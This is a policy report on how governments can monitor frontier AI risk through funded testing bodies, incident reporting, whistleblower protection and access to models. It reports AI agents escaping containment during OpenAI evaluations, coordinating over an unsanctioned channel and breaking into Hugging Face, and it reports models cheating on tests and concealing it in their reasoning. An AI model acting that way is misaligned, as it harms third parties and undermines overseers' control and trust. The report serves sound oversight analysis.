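# Expert bodies, information sharing and whistleblower protection for monitoring emerging AI risk

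## Why governments learn of AI dangers late, and the four tools proposed

Governments get most of what they know about the dangers of advanced AI from the companies that build it. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are usually called frontier developers, though each law defines the group differently, by computing power, revenue or spending. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed four tools to make governments less dependent on what these companies choose to tell them: a funded public body that can test AI systems, secure channels for sharing findings, legal protection for insiders who report danger, and authority to intervene early enough to change the outcome. The problem was clear in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company and OpenAI took a week to find out.

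### The intrusion of July 2026

That summer OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several of its models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. These evaluations measured how well the models could attack software, and OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions on computers with no person directing each step, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a containment failure, in which an AI system under test or in training reaches systems that its developer meant to keep it out of.

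During those three days OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public on 16 July, having already gone to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack, in more than 17,000 recorded actions, and that Hugging Face did not know which model powered it. So on 16 July the authorities could know that an AI system had attacked a company, but Hugging Face could not tell them whose system it was.

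The next day OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report for this detail. On 19 July an internal alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network, and on 20 July its investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident".

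The date of 20 July comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and other accounts don't quite match it. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its own agent as soon as it read the post of 16 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a third version, based on a talk by OpenAI staff, in which OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's chronology is the most detailed, but it is the company's account of its own failure. Accounts also differ on when the hacking began, and a later analysis by Hugging Face put it between 9 and 13 July, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

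OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to study how the agents behaved. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its technical report. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the period from 26 June to 13 July. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not sanctioned, about 700 of which went on to take part in the attack. The public learned these important facts because OpenAI had agreed to let the investigators in, but not until six weeks after the event. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to OpenAI that it had picked the investigators itself and supervised their access. The investigation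 also left out the first signs in May and the agents' activity in OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

It is harder to establish what the US government knew and when. On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed, but *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Rozen, 2026) does not say when. That same day The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified any federal agency, and the FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Legislators clearly had less information, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still requesting a briefing on 31 July. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states sent OpenAI a letter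 that relied on "public reporting" for its account of the facts. They asked the company to preserve its records and ensure that no employee suffered for whistleblowing.

### The information gap

Before releasing a model, a developer knows how much computing power went into training it, how it scored on dangerous tasks and which safeguards were running at the time. The developer also has the logs, which often include the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A government can see only the products on sale, the documents companies publish, and whatever else companies volunteer or are legally required to report.

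Much of what governments do see arrives around the time of public release. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026), the White House's voluntary framework of summer 2026 encouraged companies to share covered models as close to release as possible, and the administration kept much of the arrangement secret. Even a thorough check at release would have missed the model that drove most of the attack in the July intrusion, because it was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

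A check on a released product might also have missed this behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the evaluation that had gone wrong. OpenAI found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A government tester who saw only the customer version could therefore have badly misjudged the version used inside the company.

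The gap grows when companies use models internally before releasing them, or never release them. Engineers at some frontier developers report that current models write most of the code for the next generation (Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Radical Optionality*). A model used this way can act on a company's own network for as long as the company likes before anyone outside has access to it. In September, Casar was still asking OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had exceeded its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone.

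Nobody in government could have answered that for the industry as a whole. In July OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which pointed out that silence from the others proves nothing either way. (California's law, on KQED's reading, did not oblige OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face intrusion.)

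A lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in November gives some indication of the gap's size. Bonta called the Hugging Face intrusion "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had made 27 of those cases public. The figure of 27 is third-hand, from SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report relaying NBC News, and it remains an allegation. OpenAI replied that its effort to address such activity had been "extensive and transparent" and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the cases that the state's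 investigation found. The incidents may differ in severity, though, and OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach.

A reporting regime should also account for a second gap, which was inside OpenAI. In late May, one internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access by an agent. In early July, the agents' activity disabled part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the company opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not understand what the earlier signs meant, the security team fixed the problems it could see, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before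 the breach. The monitors it already had were not running on these evaluations.

A law requiring OpenAI's leadership to tell the government everything it understood would probably have produced very little before 19 July. The useful information was in logs that nobody was reading, or with people lower in the company who had seen part of the problem.

### Four steps, and which tool serves each

For a warning to do any good, someone has to find the danger, pass the finding on, work out what it means, and act. At OpenAI, this process failed before any government was involved. A team found something, but the finding did not reach the right people in a form they could use, they misjudged the situation, and the tests continued. The four proposed tools are meant to give governments their own process that doesn't depend entirely on the company's.

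Finding dangers is partly the job of a technical body, a public institution whose staff can test AI models and advise government. The UK founded one in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. The nearest equivalent in the European Union is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. A technical body also helps with the third step, interpretation, because an official who has never run an evaluation can make little sense of an alert about odd activity on a research network.

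Secure channels are used to pass on information about AI risks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are harder to compel. The channels need to be secure because a detailed report of how a model escaped is also useful to anyone who wants to make it happen again.

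Legal protection for insiders helps with both finding dangers and passing on information about them when the company itself reports late, incompletely or not at all. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish the person who made it. Most such protection covers reports that somebody has broken a law, which suits AI poorly because few laws address it. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law, but might still have done great harm. The "substantial and specific danger" standard in US whistleblower law protects reports of such a danger even when nobody has acted illegally. It is not obvious that protection alone would have helped in July, because the team that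 saw the signs in May first had to recognise them as a danger.

The last step needs authority to act, meaning the legal power to demand information, inspect, order changes, restrict a model or stop an activity. Its usefulness depends on whether it can be used at a critical point, a moment when intervention can still change the outcome, such as the start of a training run, the beginning of internal use, a public release or the hours after an incident. When the fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, they told it to stop running evaluations of the kind that had gone wrong. The letter carried the threat of a lawsuit, but OpenAI could still decide whether to comply.

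### From "visibility" to capacity first

The idea that governments should first be able to see what developers are doing predates these events. In 2023 Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential blueprint. It started from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, it is hard to make a deployed model reliably safe, and capabilities spread quickly once they exist. It concluded that regulation would need a process for setting safety standards, a way to give regulators "visibility" into development, and a way to enforce the standards. Under visibility it listed disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection. Under enforcement it went as far as licensing, which would require companies to get permission to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

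*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts, of 303 invited, on 27 measures that AI companies might take. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. The measure with the widest agreement was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, including near misses, at 70 to 91 per cent depending on the risk. Agreement on whistleblower protection ranged from 66 to 75 per cent. Nearly all respondents thought both measures technically feasible.

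These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Respondents leaned towards academia and nonprofits, with industry making up 7.9 per cent of respondents but 17.2 per cent of those invited, and AI safety specialists were the largest group. The survey also collected opinions in 2024 and has no data on whether any measure worked. More importantly for this subject, the survey asked respondents to take for granted that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that a capable regulator would supervise them. That is a reasonable way to isolate the merits of a measure, but it leaves out the hardest problem, since it was doubtful whether a competent regulator would exist.

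The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required companies building the most advanced AI systems to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency in the Commerce Department. The reports would have covered matters such as internal safety tests and the protection of model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send roughly one email every few months. According to them, no affected company objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to the details and stressed the need for secure handling. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, a statute on defence production. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

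After that failure, Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, published *Radical Optionality* in April 2026. It is the fullest case so far for building the four tools before deciding on substantive rules.

The paper assumes a real possibility that within ten years somebody will develop "transformative AI", which it defines as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or which safeguards will suit them. Governments have a poor record of predicting such things, and exponential trends make prediction harder. The paper cites the International Energy Agency, which underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade.

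Rules made early can also do harm or miss their target if they rest on a wrong guess, and they tend to stay on the books. The paper's clearest example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to correct the threshold.

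They disagree with those who would leave AI to the market. They think some government oversight of a technology with major military uses is inevitable, but that the officials who impose it may not know what they are doing unless they prepare early. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting workable powers takes years. A government that starts only when the danger is obvious will act late and may well act clumsily, which is bad for the companies too.

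Winter and Bullock therefore argue that governments should build capacity first, holding off on restrictive rules while they develop what the essay's announcement calls "institutions, information channels and legal authorities". In a shorter version published days before the July intrusion, Bullock (2026) gave top priority to light-touch ways of gathering information, including whistleblower protection and reporting requirements, followed closely by hiring expert staff. The 2023 blueprint by Anderljung and colleagues called for visibility together with standards and the means to enforce them. Winter and Bullock put visibility first and consider it worth having whether or not rules follow.

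The "radical" part of the proposal is that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. The paper argues that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would be worth funding. A measure with a one in twenty chance of helping justifies its cost if the benefit, when it comes, is more than twenty times that cost. This condition is easily met when the stakes are on the scale of the industrial revolution. But the calculation works only if measures that fail lose nothing except money. A reporting channel that leaks, or a power that officials use too soon, does other damage, and the paper grants that abuse cannot be ruled out.

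Their caution is clearest at the last of the four steps. They favour flexible rules that regulators can update and conditional rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, but they deliberately left out a broad expansion of emergency powers. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they believe the government used powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries against a domestic company over a contract negotiation. But they concede that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency.

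## Founding and funding a technical body

The most basic capacity a government can build is a staff who can test AI models themselves, but funding for this varies widely between countries. *Radical Optionality* (LawAI, 2026) puts UK AISI's annual funding at £66 million. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 8 November 2026). Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute too, but there are still competing proposals for its budget.

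| Body | Annual money | Staffing | Legal basis | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million (reported 2026) | Better paid than the rest of the civil service (2026) | Government decision (2023) | Inside government, with no regulatory role |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2026) | Special hiring power capped at 15 experts (June 2026) | Executive decision, with no act of Congress (June 2026) | In the Commerce Department, reporting informally to the White House (November 2026) |
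| AI Office safety staff | EU budget | Commission staff | EU AI Act | Part of the Commission, which is also the regulator |
| German institute | Proposals of €60 million to at least €75 million (2026) | Drawn from two existing agencies (August 2026) | National Security Council decision (8 June 2026) | Unsettled |

Headcounts are a weak basis for comparing these bodies because the German institute borrows its staff, and the AI Office's safety staff belong to a larger office with other duties. For CAISI, the most important number in practice is the legal limit of 15 people whom its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may appoint under a special authority for hiring critical technical experts.

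### Science, standards or regulation

A technical body can stick to research and testing, write standards, or enforce rules. The main argument for sticking to research is that companies are more likely to give the body access. LawAI points out that a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or an office that may later become a regulator.

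Germany's temporary arrangement has this problem. The core of its institute draws on the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, which both have enforcement powers. In theory, the Network Agency could use information a developer had shared voluntarily to ask the European Commission to act against that developer. LawAI suggests the institute might give the two agencies only general findings that identify no company. That would protect the institute's access, but the agencies able to act on a danger would not learn whose model posed it.

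The AI Office has legal powers over providers, so it depends less on their goodwill, but companies have good reason to tell a regulator only what the law requires. Standards let a small staff influence tests that others run, but they take time to write, and the science may not be ready. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world.

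OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and letting it recommend safeguards, but not block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the company could release its model without penalty. OpenAI is one of the companies CAISI tests, and the deadline rule favours those companies, because any shortage of staff at CAISI would let them release models untested. Still, OpenAI is right that CAISI should be given new duties only as it acquires the people and money to perform them.

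The German decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, while outside proposals add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and loss of control over AI systems. LawAI would also include some specialised models, such as those trained on genomes, which could help somebody design a pathogen. It concedes that defining frontier AI too broadly could overstretch the institute.

### Statute or executive decision

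A government can set up a technical body quickly by executive decision. Germany's institute had a working core by early August, two months after the decision and without any legislation. CAISI began in much the same way. The Biden administration launched it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Any administration can therefore rename, redirect or close it.

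A statute is harder to undo and can settle in advance matters such as pay and publication. In 2026, members of the US House of Representatives proposed three texts that would give CAISI a statutory basis.

The most modest proposal is the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 27 April. It would create the centre for six years under the director of NIST. The centre would gain no enforcement powers, and companies would not have to share data with it.

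Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, on 18 June. The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. Members also added a duty to track AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously.

The most ambitious text is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Besides its provisions on CAISI, it would require "large frontier developers" to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally. These developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500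 million in revenue in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, arising in specified ways such as an unsupervised cyberattack.

Under the draft, developers would publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. They would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days of discovering them, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. CAISI would license independent auditors, who would check the largest companies every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also protects whistleblowers and contains long sections on AI fraud, jobs, education and research.

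In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Critics object to this restriction. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Both argue that Congress should not limit the states' authority.

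The bill that deals only with CAISI drew no opposing votes, while the draft with far more money for it is caught up in a dispute over state law. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* that in late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's bill before 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins with a Democratic majority in the House.

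The draft would also give CAISI a muddled mandate. Its 27 duties include evaluating foreign models, helping detect fraud and curating a list of occupations for AI training. The draft bars any government from using what a company shares with CAISI to regulate the activity concerned, a rule that might suit a purely scientific body. But it also directs CAISI to review audits and refer problems to the Attorney General. Before passing such a draft, Congress would need to specify which information may lead to enforcement.

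### Where it sits

Under H.R. 8516, the director of NIST or a designee would run CAISI. NIST is a measurement and standards agency, so CAISI's scientists would have colleagues who do similar work and some distance from politics. But the head of a unit inside NIST ranks low in the federal government. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report to the Secretary of Commerce or another Cabinet-level official. The Great American AI Act would have the Secretary appoint CAISI's director, who would have a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

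A security agency would offer better access to intelligence but less openness, and companies with foreign customers might hesitate to give it their models.

LawAI proposes that Germany set up its technical institute as a limited company wholly owned by the federal government, modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. SPRIND has its own law and can pay some staff more than comparable federal employees earn. The company form would make hiring and spending easier if parliament granted the necessary exemptions. It wouldn't by itself make the institute independent of ministers, because the government, as sole shareholder, would still appoint the executive director and could issue instructions.

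Location also matters somewhat. The options under discussion include Berlin, Bonn, Munich and the Saarland. LawAI leans towards Berlin because the institute will need to brief ministries at short notice and discuss classified material in person.

### How much money, and for how long

In the United States an authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a given sum on something. The money itself comes from a separate appropriations act, which may provide less or nothing. For fiscal year 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sums in the new texts are only authorisations:

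- The text of H.R. 8516 authorises $10 million, for fiscal year 2027 alone.
- H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call reports.
- The text of the Great American AI Act authorises $100 million for each of fiscal years 2027, 2028 and 2029.

Press summaries of the draft Great American AI Act have blurred the distinction between authorising money and appropriating it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the draft as appropriating the money, and Broadband Breakfast says it funds CAISI with $300 million. Even if the draft became law, CAISI would receive no money without a separate appropriation. One of the draft's co-sponsors seems to recognise this, since he mentions seeking extra money for CAISI through the 2027 appropriations process in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion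 draft of the Great American AI Act*.

In committee, Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Chairman Brian Babin suggested in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that even the proposed increases might be too small, but he did not want the question to delay the bill. $100 million would be about 0.12 per cent of the roughly $81 billion in regular discretionary spending that the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

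How long the money lasts matters almost as much as the amount. H.R. 8516 would establish the centre for six years but authorise funds for only one. Annual funding lets legislators check on a young institution, but it is hard to recruit good researchers or sign long computing contracts with a budget that ends in September. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI keep appropriated money until it was spent, but the provision creating CAISI would expire after three years. LawAI recommends self-administration, an arrangement in German law that lets some bodies carry funds from one year to the next, because research priorities in AI can change within weeks.

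The draft would also let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers, up to the cost of its work, and spend the proceeds without a further vote in Congress. The fees would help CAISI keep operating in years when Congress appropriates too little. They would also make it depend on the companies it tests for part of its income, although a compulsory fee is much safer than a voluntary payment that a displeased company can stop.

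### What $10 million buys

Obernolte admitted in committee that nobody yet knew how much funding CAISI needs. A rough calculation, in which all the cost figures are illustrative assumptions, shows what that amount depends on.

Suppose a researcher costs $400,000 a year in full, counting salary, benefits, equipment, management and office space. Then $10 million pays for 25 researchers and leaves nothing for running tests. To find a workable split, suppose also that:

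- testing one model thoroughly takes one researcher-year, for example six people for two months;
- staff spend half their time testing, and the rest building new tests, writing standards and advising officials;
- each model costs another $200,000 in computing power and outside specialists.

Because half of staff time goes elsewhere, each model ties up two researchers' annual cost, or $800,000. With the outside costs that comes to $1 million, so the budget covers ten models a year. The centre would employ 20 researchers for $8 million and spend $2 million on running the tests. In general:

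number of models = budget ÷ (cost per researcher × researcher-years per model ÷ share of time spent testing + outside cost per model)

The next table varies the two costs and rounds down to whole models.

| Assumed cost per researcher | Assumed outside cost per model | Models a year on $10 million | On $20 million | On $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $200,000 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| $600,000 | $200,000 | 7 | 14 | 71 |
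| $400,000 | $1 million | 5 | 11 | 55 |
| $600,000 | $1 million | 4 | 9 | 45 |

Winter and Bullock expected the Biden-era rule to cover about five companies. If each produced four models a year that deserved a full test, which is again an assumption, CAISI would have 20 models to test. With $10 million it could test half of them at best, and about a fifth if costs were high. With $20 million it could test all of them only under the lowest cost assumptions. These estimates exclude Chinese models, models that companies use internally and never release, and retesting after major updates.

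The higher cost estimates may well be more accurate for agents. Kapoor argues that testers who check only the final result of an agent's task can miss a serious mistake along the way, so they have to examine every step. Automated tests could save some of that labour, and OpenAI suggests using AI for assessments, but someone would then have to check the automated assessments.

The cap on special hires would also limit how much testing extra money could buy. If CAISI hired all its testers under that authority, it could have only 15, who could cover seven models a year at the assumed pace. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to H.R. 9363 to lift the cap.

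### Pay, computers and clearances

Civil service pay is the usual obstacle to hiring people who understand frontier models. LawAI cites an industry survey that found salaries for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen 45 per cent since 2023. UK AISI can pay more than the rest of the civil service. The Great American AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce set the basic pay of technical staff as high as the vice president's salary, and would abolish the cap of 15. OpenAI recommends hiring powers like those the government used for CHIPS for America, its semiconductor programme, and temporary tours of duty for experienced outsiders. High pay for a few specialists can cause resentment among colleagues on ordinary pay scales, and critics can call it favouritism, but a body that pays too little will end up relying on the companies to explain their own models.

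Temporary postings bring in current knowledge faster than training courses do, but the people posted may expect to return to a company they have tested. A public register of interests and a rule barring staff from working on their former employer's models would reduce this conflict of interest. However, because there are so few leading companies, the rule may exclude a recruit from much of the work.

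A technical body must also decide whose computers to use. Its own machines keep tests confidential and free of the developer's influence, but they become outdated quickly and are more expensive than borrowed ones. UK AISI has priority access to computing power, and H.R. 8516 would have the American centre draw on resources from industry, universities and government laboratories. Testing on a developer's machines may be the only way to reach some unreleased models, but the developer can then see what the testers are looking for. OpenAI also wants CAISI to have access to classified computing, so that it can run tests involving secret information about weapons or cyberattacks.

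The body must be able to contain the AI systems it tests, wherever the computers are. LawAI counts UK AISI, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among the organisations that announced serious containment failures in the weeks before 24 August 2026. Government testers can lose control of an agent too, so an evaluation budget needs to include money for isolating and monitoring agents.

Security clearances raise a similar trade-off. Staff without clearance cannot see the intelligence needed to judge whether a model gives an attacker anything new. But requiring clearance for everyone slows recruitment and rules out many foreign researchers, in a field where talent is scarce. A sensible compromise is to clear a small team for classified tests and keep other jobs open to people without clearance. The danger is that the cleared team's habits spread until the whole body treats its results as secret.

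### The right to publish, and CAISI's year

When a technical body publishes its work, outside researchers can find errors in its tests and the public can see whether it is working. Publishing also makes results harder for a minister or a company to suppress. The case against publishing is strongest for details that would help an attacker, but companies also have real trade secrets. The body can publish its methods and conclusions while withholding both kinds of information.

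Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI could not publish information that a company had shared voluntarily unless the company agreed. It is unclear whether the results of CAISI's own tests on a shared model would count as such information. If they did, a company could veto an unfavourable report. A better rule would let companies protect their secrets but leave the body free to publish its own findings. H.R. 8516 would provide a useful safeguard by holding the centre to scientific integrity policies and letting staff report violations confidentially.

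CAISI had no such protection in 2026. A former Anthropic researcher became its director in April, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. In May, White House officials had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

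In June, after President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. The Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say, and resented the order because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

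CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Stanciuc (2026) reported his departure in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of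 national intelligence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees Clayton's appointment as part of a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy.

So far, events fit the worrying reading better than the hopeful one. Before the new reporting line became known, White House officials had removed a director and an announcement, and administration officials had stopped the reports. The promised benefits remain speculation. The reporting line is also informal, so no public document sets out what the White House may ask for or change. The hopeful reading is still plausible, since OpenAI also wants CAISI to have a more senior patron, and a technical body is of little use if nobody senior listens to it. A larger budget and a return to regular publication would be good evidence for this reading.

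### Signs that a body is failing

People outside government can see much of this without secret information. The easiest sign to spot is a vacancy at the top. By 8 November, CAISI had been without a permanent director for more than 15 weeks. An acting head can keep tests running, but will find it harder to refuse a minister's request or promise a recruit that the job will last.

Unpublished results are harder to judge, because a body that publishes nothing may be keeping its work secret, doing poor work or doing none. Outsiders can tell these cases apart if the body regularly publishes the number of models it has tested, even without naming them. Budgets are public, so anyone can check whether a body has money beyond the current year and whether Congress or parliament has appropriated it.

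Under H.R. 8516 a company could decline to share a model, so access would depend on company goodwill. A good annual report would include how often companies refused, how late they gave access and whether the tested version matched the one in use. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear what government testing is for if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up internal evaluations or hire outside evaluators. One reason for government testing is that companies can dismiss the evaluators they hire, but this reason is not persuasive if companies can also refuse government testing.

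Departures to companies that staff have tested are a sign of failure when many people go or when they leave soon after a favourable report. The Associated Press mentions departures from CAISI but not where people went. A technical body should publish each year how many staff leave and where they go. Some movement is healthy, since former testers may improve safety inside a company. A long ban on such moves would deter many of the people a government most needs to hire, so a shorter waiting period, with pay for those it keeps out of work, is probably better.

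## Getting access to models and checking what companies say

Even a well-funded technical body can judge only what it is allowed to examine. A developer can show outsiders just the product it sells, or its whole operation, including models it never releases. With deeper access, outsiders can rule out more mistakes, but the access costs more and exposes more secrets.

### What an examiner needs to see

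A released model is the easiest to examine because anyone can buy access to it. With this kind of access, which researchers call black-box access, testers can send the model requests and study its answers to learn whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help. If the model refuses, though, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer.

Testers need the model with its safeguards switched off to see what could happen if somebody got around the safeguards or stole the model. On 1 December UK AISI published tests of this kind on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve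 hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

These results don't measure the danger to a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the simulated network had no human defenders and no real users. Sol's failures don't prove that it is harmless either. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A failed test may only mean that the testers gave the model too little computing power or poor tools.

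An examiner also needs to know about unreleased versions. A developer keeps many models at once, including research models, customised versions for particular clients and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging all of a developer's models by the best-behaved one. Records of how a company uses its computing power help an examiner find undisclosed models, because a large training run uses chips whether or not the company reports it.

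Internal logs show what models did in real work as well as in tests. But an examiner who reads only the chain of thought can miss a lot. In July UK AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating on tests had tried to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. Logs are also too long for anyone to read in full, so examiners need to draw their own samples rather than accept the company's selection.

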